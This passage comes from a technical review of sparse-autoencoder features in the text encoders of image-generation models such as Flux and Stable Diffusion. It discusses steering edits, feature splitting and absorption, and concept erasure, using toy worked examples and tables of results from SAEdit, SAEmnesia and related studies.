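| phrase only | x + λc | (15, 1, 3) |
| phrase minus offset | x + λc − λb | (10, 1, 3) |
| phrase minus error | x + λc − λe | (15, 0.9, 3.1) |

Comparing the full edit with "phrase minus offset" isolates the effect of the SAE's features, because the two edits differ only in λe. The offset usually lies near the average of the training vectors, so an experimenter could estimate it without an SAE by averaging the vectors of a few thousand prompts. The other two edits keep the offset and change the shared component by half, which could easily explain any poor pictures they produce.

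The evidence for this comparison is one figure of example pictures in which the concept to remove is nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram report that all three simpler edits either left some unsafe content or made the picture worse. They conclude that no linear approximation captures what their method does and that the full formula is necessary.

They may be right that removing e helps. The SAE could keep the parts of "winter" that its features can express and filter out grammar and other irrelevant information. That would be useful, but it would be a property of the dictionary as a whole. The full edit could also work better because it is stronger. In the toy SAE without TopK, the decoded vector was about a third longer than the original, so the same λ gave a larger step. A few pictures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and without a count of successes we don't know how much better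 the full edit did than "phrase minus offset".

Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison with numerical scores. They steered portraits with the SAE's output and with the raw vector of the phrase, then gave the pictures an edit score and an identity score. The edit score is the average of three marks out of five from a multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL, for the success of the edit, preservation of identity and realism. The identity score comes from a face-recognition network.

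| Attribute | Edit score, SAE | Edit score, raw phrase | Identity, SAE | Identity, raw phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 4.05 | 3.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| smile | 4.27 | 4.22 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| makeup | 4.29 | 3.96 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| average | 4.20 | 3.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The SAE did better on every attribute, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its directions carry a purer signal than the raw vectors. But the raw edit here is "phrase only", which includes the offset. In the invented example above, that edit moves the vector more than five times as far as the full edit does, mostly along the component that all prompts share. One would expect such a large, unspecific step to cause a loss of identity. The edit score has the same problem, because identity and realism supply two of its three marks. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain in a comparison with "phrase minus offset".

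### Why success with a group is weak evidence about one feature

The better an SAE reconstructs a phrase such as "winter", the less we can learn about its features from the picture. If the reconstruction were perfect, e would be zero and the edit would be x + λ(c − b), which doesn't depend on the dictionary. An SAE with a clean winter feature would then add the same vector as an SAE with only mixtures of snow, forests and Christmas, and the image network would draw the same picture.

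Steering with a group of features can also change a single concept even when each feature in the group mixes several. Suppose one coordinate represents winter and another is positive for streets and negative for forests. A "snowy street" feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a "snowy forest" feature has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Raising either one alone changes the setting along with the season. If the phrase "winter" activates both at a strength of 1, their sum is (1.6, 0), which adds only winter. A perfect winter edit therefore doesn't show that either feature stands for a single concept.

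Any feature in the group could have caused the change in the bench's style at high strengths, so the change doesn't show that the group's winter feature, if there is one, affects style. The dictionary may contain a feature that would add winter without changing the bench.

Sorting the SAE's activations for "winter" would show whether one feature supplies most of the change or hundreds each supply a little. Every feature direction has length 1, so a feature's activation is proportional to the length of its contribution to the edit. The features with the largest activations could then go through the single-feature test. He and colleagues found one feature that removed almost as much nudity as twenty features did. Nobody has published a sorted list of activations for winter, fog or golden hour.

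### SAEdit's narrower groups

Kamenetsky and colleagues try to keep only the features that belong to an edit. For a pair of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", their method keeps the target prompt's activations for the features that pass a ratio test and sets all the others to zero. The resulting sparse list of 65,536 numbers is the edit direction for that pair.

They repeat this for 100 pairs written by GPT-5 and use singular value decomposition to combine the 100 lists into one direction. Suppose a laughing feature has the value 4 in every list, and each list also has an accidental feature, such as a beach or a cake, that has the value 1 and appears in no other list. With one pair, the accidental feature is 25 percent as strong as the laughing feature. With N pairs, each accidental feature is only 25/N percent as strong, which is 0.25 percent for 100 pairs.

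A feature that appears in every list doesn't shrink in this way. If each of the 100 target prompts also activates a feature for open mouths with the value 2, that feature remains half as strong as the laughing feature in the final direction. The procedure therefore removes incidental details of the setting but keeps whatever regularly accompanies the concept, as snow might well do in a seasonal edit.

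To edit a picture, Kamenetsky and colleagues add the direction to one token, for example "woman", and decode the result:

x′ = D(z(x) + ωd) + b

Here d is the direction and ω is the strength. Because they choose which token to edit, they can make one person in a picture older and leave the other unchanged. Setting ω = 0 returns the SAE's reconstruction of the original vector, although they write that it returns the original vector itself. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct is therefore missing from the edited token at every strength.

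The strength also varies while the image network draws the picture. At step t it is

ωₜ = min(e^(tω) − 1, τ)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and τ is a cap equal to 15ω. If t counts the steps and ω is 0.1, the strength is 0.11 at step 1, 0.65 at step 5, and 1.5 from step 10 onwards. Early steps settle the layout of a picture and later ones fill in detail, so this schedule protects the layout whatever direction the edit uses.

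Kamenetsky and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. In an edit that made a woman look angry, a direction from one pair was too weak. A direction from many pairs gave the right expression but slightly changed her hair colour, her necklace and the texture of her dress. Adding the schedule removed these unwanted changes. Across their full test set, using many pairs also made the edits stronger, and the schedule preserved more of the original picture. SAEdit therefore avoids some unwanted changes because of the timing of its edits, not because of the features.

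### What the SAEdit evaluation covers

The test set has 63 source pictures, made from 21 prompts with three seeds each. Every prompt describes a person. The edits are smiling, laughing, surprised, old, young and curly hair, plus beard and bald for the men, for a total of 432 combinations of picture and edit. Kamenetsky and colleagues generated each combination at three to five strengths. They measured the edit with a VQA score and the change from the original with LPIPS, and they report a better balance between the two than any competing method.

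The user study used a sample of 20 of these edits and collected 390 comparisons between SAEdit and another method. The competing methods all use models from the Flux family. Flux Kontext edits pictures from written instructions, and the study controlled its strength through either the guidance scale or rewritten instructions. FluxSpace changes activations inside the image network.

| Competitor | Preserves the image better | Follows the prompt better | Preferred overall |
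|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, guidance scale | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, rewritten instructions | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

Each percentage is the share of comparisons that SAEdit won. If the 390 responses were spread evenly, each row is based on about 98 of them, and most of the figures have a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. The two preservation results near 60 percent are therefore close to an even split, but the overall preference for SAEdit is clear in every row.

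This is solid evidence that SAEdit edits faces well. The evidence doesn't cover season, lighting or style, because none of the 432 edits changes any of them. Golden hour, falling snow and a coastal storm appear in the test prompts only as backgrounds that the edit should leave unchanged. Kamenetsky and colleagues show seasonal changes in a few example pictures of non-human subjects, along with changes of colour and shape.

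One limitation they state is that some complex edits were cleaner when they chose or removed a few entries in the direction by hand. The automatic procedure had evidently included features that caused off-target changes, or left out useful ones. That removing a few features could help is encouraging, because it means the harm was concentrated in those few. They don't report how many entries a typical direction has, how many edits needed manual changes, or which features they changed. They attribute other failures, such as a beard that turned a woman into a man, to associations in the image model.

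Kamenetsky and colleagues also argue that the SAE finds cleaner directions than the raw T5 vectors provide. They support this with two example edits in which interpolating the T5 vectors either changed too little or altered unwanted parts of the scene. The appendix adds no numbers for this comparison. The nearest competitor in their measurements is AttrCtrl, which finds directions in the text space of CLIP, a different encoder.

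### A numerical comparison with raw text directions

Ekin and Gandelsman supply the missing numbers in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (March 2026), where they find a direction for a concept without an SAE. A language model writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "smiling" and "neutral". Ekin and Gandelsman average the encoder's output vectors for the words that express each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. To edit a picture, they add this direction to tokens that a language model selects from the prompt.

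A test with 198 prompts included a comparison of this method with SAEdit on Flux. The gain in the table is the rise in a VQA score for the target attribute. The distance is DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, and a lower value means the edited picture stays closer to the original.

| Kind of edit | Gain, SAEdit | Gain, raw direction | Distance, SAEdit | Distance, raw direction |
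|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole scene (season, time of day, rain and others) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| style (cartoon, anime, Ghibli, photorealism) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| local (smile, age, rust, wetness) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

SAEdit came closest to the raw direction on local edits, which include the smiles and ages that its inventors had tested. For whole scenes, its gain was little more than a third of the raw direction's, and for styles it had almost no effect. Its pictures stayed closer to the originals in every row. Ekin and Gandelsman attribute this mainly to failed edits, since a picture that hardly changes will resemble the original.

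The whole-scene figures come closest to measuring how well features from a prompt SAE steer season and lighting. The results are weak, but they are averages over seven kinds of edit, including crowds, camera zoom and whether a person is sitting, and there is no separate score for season. The raw edit gains 0.60 at a distance of 0.32, so it changes far more of the picture than SAEdit does at 0.09, and the table doesn't show what the raw edit would gain at that smaller distance.

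The conditions may also have favoured the raw direction. Ekin and Gandelsman ran the released SAEdit code but found no clear instructions for building new sets of prompt pairs, so they had a language model write the rest in a format similar to the published examples. SAEdit also used the tokens selected for their method, and its SAE was trained mostly on captions about people. Their own method searched for a suitable range of strengths and applied whole-scene edits at full strength from the first step.

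In the same paper, Ekin and Gandelsman calculated the cosine similarity between their directions and SAEdit's, a smaller measurement that is perhaps more relevant to the question of single concepts. It was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". Two random directions in T5's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the two methods' directions have almost nothing in common. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that there are several valid ways to steer towards one concept.

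This seems right for smiles, because both methods can produce them. It also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of how the encoder represents a concept. If two nearly perpendicular directions both make a person smile, we can't tell from the edits which of them, if either, is the encoder's own direction for smiling. For anime, a simpler explanation is that SAEdit's direction may not have represented anime at all, since SAEdit did so poorly on styles.

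The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. When Ekin and Gandelsman added their direction to every token instead of only the selected ones, the average distance from the original rose from 0.20 to 0.34, while the gain rose only from 0.38 to 0.44. Kim and Ghadiyaram's formula also changes every token, so some of its side effects, such as the altered bench, may come from the choice of tokens and not from the features.

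More recent work tries to make the groups smaller and less dependent on judgement. *Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering*, presented at ICML 2026, criticises earlier methods for choosing features by rules of thumb and setting the strength by hand. It treats the choice of features as a regression problem, with a penalty that sets most features' weights to zero. A second fit corrects the remaining weights, and an automatic search then picks the strength. The abstract reports a better balance between making the edit, preserving the rest of the image and keeping it sharp, with examples such as "sunglasses" and "made of stone". The method still steers with a set of features, and it would be useful to measure how many it selects for winter or golden hour.

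## When one concept is spread over several features

A steering method may need many features to add winter to an image because the SAE never learned a single feature for it. Training can divide a concept among several features that each cover part of it, which researchers call "feature splitting". It can also produce a general winter feature that stays inactive on the winter prompts that a more specific feature covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

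### Splitting into narrower features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case that Bricken and colleagues found in a language model. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin and colleagues found two features for text that starts with L in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. The concept of winter could split in the same way, into one feature for winter forests and another for winter streets.

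Each part can meet the reading requirement under a narrower label, and an experimenter who finds all the parts can recombine them. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the most useful feature alone, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly raised the score for the letter L but made little difference for N. The same procedure would work on prompt vectors with labels for winter.

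Splitting is a bigger problem for the writing requirement. If a feature is active only on winter forests, its direction may include trees, so adding it to a street scene may change more than the season.

### Winter and snow with two features

A small example shows how absorption follows from the training loss. Suppose 100 prompts mention winter, and 90 of them also mention snow. We represent winter as the vector (1, 0) and snow as (0, 1), and ignore everything else in the prompts. A prompt that mentions only winter is then (1, 0), and one that mentions both is (1, 1). The SAE has two features, whose directions have length 1.

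| Dictionary | Squared error, one feature active | L1 cost, two features allowed |
|---|---|---|
| winter (1, 0) and snow (0, 1) | 90 | 190 |
| winter-with-snow (0.71, 0.71) and winter (1, 0) | 0 | 137 |

With one active feature per prompt, the first dictionary reconstructs the 10 plain prompts perfectly but must leave out either winter or snow from each of the other 90, which adds a squared error of 1 each time. The second dictionary represents a snowy prompt with the combined feature at an activation of 1.41 and a plain one with the winter feature at 1, so it has no error. Its winter feature is therefore inactive on 90 of the 100 winter prompts.

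If two features can be active at once, both dictionaries can reconstruct every prompt, but the older L1 penalty on the sum of the activations is lower for the second. With the first, the 90 snowy prompts have activations of 1 and 1 and the 10 plain ones have a single activation of 1, which adds up to 190. With the second, the sum is 90 × 1.41 + 10 × 1, or about 137. To get this lower sum, the encoder has to keep the winter feature inactive when there is snow. The encoder row (1, −1) does this by giving 1 for a plain winter prompt and 0 for a snowy one.

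Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version with a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The winter feature's encoder row becomes (1, −δ), and the snow feature's direction becomes (δ, 1). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p is the share of inputs with both concepts and q the share with only the general one, the L1 cost per input is

p(2 − δ) + q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the loss falls from 1.9 to 1.0 as δ rises. The proof lets the snow direction grow longer than 1, so this drop is larger than it would be in an SAE that fixes the length. In such an SAE, the loss is p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + q, which falls from 1.90 to 1.37. It still falls at every step, so ordinary training can gradually reach full absorption.

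They also tested whether training produces this result. They built vectors by combining four properties, each represented by a direction at right angles to the others, and trained SAEs with four features on 100 million of these vectors. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific property could occur only together with a more general one, the general property's feature was inactive whenever the specific property was present, and the direction of the specific property's feature contained both properties.

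TopK has no L1 penalty, so with k = 2 and nothing else in the prompt, the two dictionaries would be equally good. But a real prompt contains other concepts, and the combined feature frees one of the k places for another concept, which can lower the error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs trained on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B.

Adding more features would not make the general feature activate whenever its concept is present. If the SAE had a third feature for snow alone, the sparsest way to represent a snowy winter would still be the combined feature, and the winter feature would still be inactive.

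In the example, snow never appears without winter. Adding a few prompts that have snow but no winter, such as glaciers in July, would weaken the effect, because the combined feature would reconstruct each one as half winter and half snow, with a squared error of 0.5. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the specific property occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general feature then stayed active when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption. In a collection of a few thousand prompts, though, every mention of snow could easily be in a winter scene, and then nothing in the data would keep the absorption partial.

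### How absorption shows in tests

The absorbed winter feature has perfect precision, and its strongest examples would all be winter scenes. Its recall in the example is 10 percent, but would be 50 percent on a test set in which half the winter prompts mention snow. Overall recall therefore depends mostly on the share of winter prompts in the test set that mention snow. It is more useful to report recall separately for winter prompts that don't mention snow, where it is 100 percent, and for those that do, where it is zero. A feature that detects only the word "winter" also has low recall, but it misses winter prompts that lack the word, while an absorbed feature misses those that contain an additional concept.

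The pattern is harder to see when the general concept varies in strength, as winter does. Chanin and colleagues simulated this too:

| Strength of general property | Specific property | Activation of general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | present | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | present | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | present | 0 |

At a threshold of zero, such a feature would detect severe snowy winters but miss mild ones, and at half its maximum activation it would miss both. If recall drops sharply at higher thresholds, but only for prompts with snow, an experimenter should suspect partial absorption.

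Editing gives another sign, because the concept survives the removal of its apparent feature. The outcome depends on how the experimenter removes it. These are three edits to the snowy prompt (1, 1):

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| set the winter feature's activation to zero | (1, 1), no change |
| subtract the winter direction | (0, 1), snow without winter |
| set the winter-with-snow feature's activation to zero | (0, 0), both gone |

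The first edit does nothing because the activation was already zero. The second works because absorption leaves the winter feature's direction intact and damages only its encoder row. The absorbed feature can therefore meet both requirements for monosemanticity. It is active only on winter prompts, and its direction adds only winter. However, its activation is a very poor indicator of which prompts involve winter. The combined feature is active on most winter prompts, but using it to change the season also changes the snow.

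Chanin and colleagues traced a case in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", and a feature for "short" was active instead. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's own vectors, to find the direction for an initial S. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main feature's value. But it was about five times as active as the main feature is on words that activate it, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

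Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the probe's direction was removed from that feature, switching it off no longer had this effect. The "short" feature had therefore carried the information about S in place of the general S feature.

An experimenter could repeat this with winter. A linear probe trained on labelled prompts would give a direction for winter that doesn't depend on the SAE. The experimenter could then look at the prompts that the probe correctly classifies as winter but on which none of the candidate features is active. If one other feature is active on most of these prompts, points partly along the probe's direction, and switching it off removes winter from the pictures, that feature has probably absorbed the concept. Chanin and colleagues divide the number of such cases by the number of examples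 that the probe classifies correctly, and call the result the absorption rate.

Removing a concept requires switching off its features on every token, because a copy of the concept can remain elsewhere in the prompt. Beyond layer 17 of Gemma, information about a word's first letter had already moved to another token, so switching off features on the original word had little effect and the measure stopped working. CLIP likewise passes information about winter to the end token and the padding.

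Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and believe their measure underestimates it. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active features. SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with many had the reverse. None matched the linear probe. The SAEs for CLIP prompts have up to half a million features with 32 or 64 active, so their design doesn't protect them from absorption. But absorption in prompt representations could be milder than these results suggest, because concepts such as snow and winter don't always occur together, while a word like "short" always begins with S. The studies of prompt SAEs described so far don't report a rate.

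### Why a larger dictionary doesn't settle the matter

Leask and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size gives each concept exactly one feature, as might happen if splitting and absorption depend on size. They used SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 features, added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the feature mostly duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. Small dictionaries therefore miss concepts altogether, as well as representing them too broadly.

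A large dictionary may also spread one concept over several features, each combining it with another concept. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine combined features, such as "blue square", can do it with only one active. Similarly, if each prompt pairs one of four seasons with one of five kinds of place, nine separate features would need two active per prompt, and 20 combined features would need one. Since training rewards sparsity, a dictionary with enough room may contain "winter street" and "winter forest" but no separate feature for "winter".

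To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four parts from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

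The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Dividing a direction into meaningful parts also doesn't show that the model processes it as a compound. But the results are a strong reason to doubt that there is a complete and unique list of single concepts that an SAE of the right size would find. One SAE may have a feature for winter while another, trained on the same prompts, represents winter only through combinations of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

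### Erasing a style with a list of features

Tian and colleagues built their erasing method on the assumption that a concept is a combination of features. To remove an artist from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they first select features for the artist's name. A name usually has several tokens, so they score each feature by its highest activation on any of them and select the features with the highest scores.

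Some of these features also serve other concepts, perhaps painting in general. The method therefore repeats the selection for a set of concepts to keep and deletes every feature that appears on any of their lists:

F(target only) = F(target) \ (F(kept 1) ∪ F(kept 2) ∪ …)

The backslash means "without". When there are several targets, the method merges the remaining lists. Xie and colleagues use shared and specific weights, which are a gradual version of this deletion.

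Deletion can fail if the SAE has absorbed the concept. For example, the target might be winter, and the kept concepts might include a glacier in July. In the two-feature example, the glacier prompt activates the winter-with-snow feature, so the method deletes that feature from the target's list. Only the plain winter feature remains, and it is inactive whenever there is snow, so changing its activation has no effect on 90 of the 100 winter prompts.

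For each prompt, the method multiplies the activations of the listed features by a factor τ and decodes the result. In tests with factors between −8 and 0, τ = −2 was enough to remove artists' styles. Tian and colleagues call this deactivating features, but a negative factor also pushes the vector in the opposite direction. This may compensate for parts of the style in features not on the list.

The main test measured how well the pictures matched their prompts after 100 artists were removed at once. The table gives this match as a CLIP score multiplied by 100.

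| Prompts | Original model | After erasing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 erased artists | 29.72 | 19.88 |
| 100 other artists | 29.02 | 29.02 |
| 100 celebrities | 34.87 | 34.87 |
| COCO captions | 31.02 | 31.02 |
| prompts by Stable Diffusion users | 32.17 | 31.91 |

The fall of almost 10 points for the erased artists is good evidence that the listed features together carry much of what the model needs for these styles, but it doesn't show that they carry only style. The test prompts were short templates, such as "Image in the style of" or "A famous artwork by", followed by a name. They specified no subject, so the score can't show whether the edit would also have removed a requested subject, such as a harbour.

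The unchanged scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from a gate. The method compares each original vector with its edited reconstruction, and if the difference is below a threshold, the model continues with the original vector and generates the same image it would have without the method. A prompt that names an erased artist activates the listed features strongly, so the two vectors differ a lot. A feature with activation a contributes (1 − τ)²a² to the squared difference, or 9a² for τ = −2, compared with a² if the method only set it to zero.

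The identical scores therefore show that the gate blocks the edit on prompts that don't name an erased artist. They provide very little evidence about what the features would do to those prompts, because the edit never reached the image. The method had also deleted the 100 other artists' features from the list, so this wasn't a test on unfamiliar artists.

The users' prompts are more informative because the SAE had not seen them in training. With factors below −2, more than 95 percent of them passed the gate unedited. If about 5 percent were edited, the average fall of 0.26 across all the prompts implies an average fall of about 5 points per edited prompt, half the fall for the erased artists. Part of this could be correct erasure, since users often put artists' names in their prompts. Running the other 100 artists with the gate switched off would directly test whether the listed features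 are specific to their targets.

The gate also keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting these prompts. An experimenter could avoid that error without a gate by adding only the decoded change to the original vector, as Shivam and colleagues do, and could then test the features on every prompt.

### Tying each concept to one feature

*SAEmnesia* (2026) aims to prevent splitting through training. It starts with an ordinary TopK SAE, finds the feature most specific to each concept, then continues training with labels from the prompts. It works inside the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5, not on prompt vectors, and covers 20 object types and 50 styles.

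The main addition to the loss is −log σ(v) for every concept present in an example. Here v is the value of the concept's assigned feature before TopK, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 if v is 0 and falls to 0.05 if v is 3, so minimizing it makes the feature more likely to be active when its concept is present. Another term discourages correlations between object features and style features, and a small L1 penalty keeps activations low.

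For winter and snow, this loss removes the incentive for absorption. With the published weights of 3 for the label term and 0.01 for the L1 penalty, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 0.006 per snowy prompt. But it also leaves the winter feature at 0 instead of 1 on those prompts, which raises the label term by about 0.43, roughly seventy times as much.

SAeUron, the comparison method in the next table, uses an SAE on the same image network without labels. A classifier judges which objects and styles appear in the pictures.

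| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| erased object no longer recognised | 87.16% | 94.65% |
| other objects still recognised | 85.57% | 91.39% |
| styles still recognised | 74.14% | 88.48% |
| average of these three | 82.29% | 91.51% |
| erasure after removing nine objects | 64% | 92.4% |
| other content kept after removing nine objects | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| settings to try for each concept | 210 | 7 |

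The last row shows that splitting a concept across several features leaves more settings to search. For SAeUron, the researchers had to search through 30 possible sets of features and seven strengths. With one feature per concept, the search covers only the strengths.

Using labels also concentrated each concept in fewer features. For flowers, the researchers calculated each feature's share of the total activation on pictures with flowers and subtracted its share on other pictures. With labels, the highest difference rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Since 32 features are active at a time, with an average share of about 3 percent, this is a clear but not very large peak. A simple classifier recognised the 20 kinds of object almost as well from the single best feature as from all features, which is a stronger result.

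The one-to-one match is less complete than these figures suggest. The label term rewards a feature for being active when its concept is present but does not directly penalise it for being active at other times. In both the ordinary SAE and the labelled version, cats and dogs shared their most active feature at 10 of the 50 drawing steps. A variant in which all features competed for each label removed the overlap, but its average score was only 79.9 percent. The term that penalises correlations applies only between objects and styles, so nothing in the loss would separate winter from snow if they belonged to the same group. After nine objects were removed, the classifier no longer recognised almost 40 percent of the content that should have stayed.

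Labels made almost no difference for styles. The rate of successful erasure rose from 95.80 to 96.60 percent, while recognition of the other styles fell slightly. The advantage here is mainly that one feature is enough to erase a style.

El Harzli and colleagues trained a supervised SAE on about 1,500 prompts. Its design rules out absorption in prompt representations, because a concept's block has the same values in every prompt with that concept. A block for winter could not become inactive when the prompt also includes snow. They also left some combinations of concepts out of the training prompts, and the image model could still draw them from the decoded vectors. For example, it drew blond characters with blue eyes in settings where the training prompts had included none.

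This design still depends on varied prompts. If all 100 winter prompts mentioned snow, the decoder could split the snow between the winter and snow blocks in any way and reconstruct the prompts equally well. The 10 plain winter prompts rule this out, because the winter block has to reconstruct them by itself. El Harzli and colleagues suggest reducing off-target changes by using larger blocks and more prompts with different combinations of concepts.

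### What a labelled feature can establish

The original claim is that an SAE finds single concepts in prompt representations without being told what to look for. A labelled feature supports part of this claim. If a feature trained to represent winter passes the reading and writing tests on new prompts, then the text encoder's vectors contain a usable direction for winter, and the image network responds to it. If an ordinary SAE failed to find that direction, the failure would then be due to the SAE rather than the encoder.

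But the labels also decide what counts as one concept. The researchers chose "winter" over "snowy winter" before training, and with other labels they might have obtained an equally good feature for "snowy winter". The winter feature therefore can't be evidence that the text encoder itself represents winter as a single unit. The version that El Harzli and colleagues tested can't even be tested on whether it detects concepts in new prompts, because it has no encoder to compute which concepts are active. They list its inability to discover new features as one of its limitations.

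In an *SAEmnesia* experiment that comes closer to the original question, the researchers trained with labels for half of the styles, then tried to erase the other half. They chose a feature for each of these styles by its activations, as in an ordinary SAE. Erasure succeeded in 53.07 percent of cases, compared with 50.69 percent for SAeUron and more than 96 percent for labeled styles. Supervision gave the labeled styles their own features but hardly improved the rest of the dictionary.

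## When one feature carries several concepts

An SAE trained without labels can also make the opposite error and represent two concepts with a single feature. Raising that feature to change one concept then changes the other in the picture too. The same side effect can have other causes. The text encoder may never have separated the concepts, or the image network may produce both even when the SAE has separated them and only one changes in the prompt representation. Experimenters need to rule out these causes before attributing an unwanted change to a merged feature.

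### How training merges two concepts

Suppose the training prompts include 95 landscapes at golden hour, 5 portraits at golden hour and 200 landscapes in ordinary daylight. We represent golden hour as (1, 0) and a landscape as (0, 1), and ignore everything else. The SAE has two features for these concepts, and only one can be active per prompt. One is a plain landscape feature, which reconstructs the daylight landscapes perfectly. The table compares two candidates for the other.

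| Second feature | Squared error, golden-hour landscapes | Squared error, golden-hour portraits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden hour (1, 0) | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| golden hour with landscape (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Training strongly favours the merged feature. A third feature for golden hour alone would remove the remaining error of 2.5, but in a real corpus with thousands of other concepts, a feature for one of those may reduce the error by more. No feature here stands for golden hour alone, whereas in the winter-and-snow example a plain winter feature remained beside the combined one.

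The merged feature would still pass the reading test. If its encoder row equals its direction, its value is 1.41 on the golden-hour landscapes and 0.71 on both the portraits and the daylight landscapes. But the plain landscape feature has a value of 1 on the daylight landscapes, so TopK keeps that feature and sets the merged one to zero. The merged feature is therefore active on every golden-hour prompt and no others, which gives it perfect precision and recall. The only sign of a problem is that its value on the portraits is half its value on the golden-hour landscapes.

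Editing can reveal that a feature combines two concepts. A daylight portrait has the vector (0, 0), and raising the feature by 1.41 changes this to (1, 1), which adds a landscape along with the light. The same edit to a picture of a valley would seem to change only the light, because the landscape is already there. Test prompts therefore have to leave out the suspected second concept.

The best-known pictures of such edits don't meet this condition. Kim and Ghadiyaram added golden hour to a prompt for a forest path and winter to a prompt for a tree with a bench. If the golden-hour edit also added landscapes, or the winter edit also added trees, the effect would be hard to see because the scenes already contained them.

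### A bearded woman and a green dog

Kamenetsky and colleagues show two failures of this kind in their SAEdit method. When they added a beard to a woman, she became a man. When they made a dog green, its texture became unnatural and it looked like a cartoon.

The tests of SAEdit could not have revealed the first failure, because they applied the beard edit only to the nine prompts that describe men (27 source pictures) and not to the twelve that describe women. SAEdit's good average scores therefore include no case in which the edit could turn a woman into a man.

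Kamenetsky and colleagues describe both requests as far outside what the image model normally produces. They hypothesize, but don't test, that the SAE can't fully separate concepts that are "fundamentally entangled in the base model's worldview". This explanation combines two different causes. The SAE learned only from the output of T5, the text encoder, and had no access to Flux, the image network. If T5 mixes beards with men, the SAE may be unable to separate them. If the association is in Flux, the woman would still become a man even if the SAE had a feature for beards alone. It's also possible that T5 separates the two concepts and the SAE merged them.

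SAEdit combines several features in one edit, so the failures could occur without any merged feature. If the prompt pairs for the beard edit were like "a person" and "a person with a beard", T5 might represent the second person as male. The ratio test would then keep a separate feature for men along with the beard feature, which could stand for beards alone.

An experimenter can check this by applying the selected features one at a time. If one feature adds the beard and another changes the person's sex, removing the second solves the problem. Kamenetsky and colleagues sometimes removed features by hand, but don't report whether they did so for the bearded woman. If a single feature causes both changes, the experimenter then needs to find out why.

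### Locating the cause

The quickest test is to leave out the SAE. The experimenter writes "a woman with a beard" in the prompt, keeps the same starting noise and counts how often a man appears. If the person remains a woman, T5 can express the combination and Flux can draw it, so the problem lies in the SAE feature. If a man still appears, the encoder or the image network is enough to explain the failure.

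The comparison should use how often plain words and the feature each produce a man, at strengths that make the beards equally visible. If plain words produce a man in 20 percent of the pictures and the feature does so in 70 percent, the encoder and the image network may account for the 20 percent. The other 50 percentage points need another explanation, and a merged feature is the obvious candidate.

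Describing the change in plain words also alters more of the prompt than SAEdit does, because it adds tokens, while SAEdit changes only the vector for "woman". A closer comparison would copy the vector for "woman" from the prompt that mentions the beard into the original prompt. This works with T5 but not with CLIP, where the vector for "woman" is the same in both prompts, so the experimenter would have to copy later vectors instead.

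The next run keeps the encoder and the SAE but replaces Flux with another image network. Kamenetsky and colleagues already did this for other edits, using Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the run needs no new training. If the woman stays a woman in Stable Diffusion's images, the likely cause is an association in Flux. If she becomes a man with both networks, the cause may be in the T5 vectors, or both networks may have learned the same association from similar pictures.

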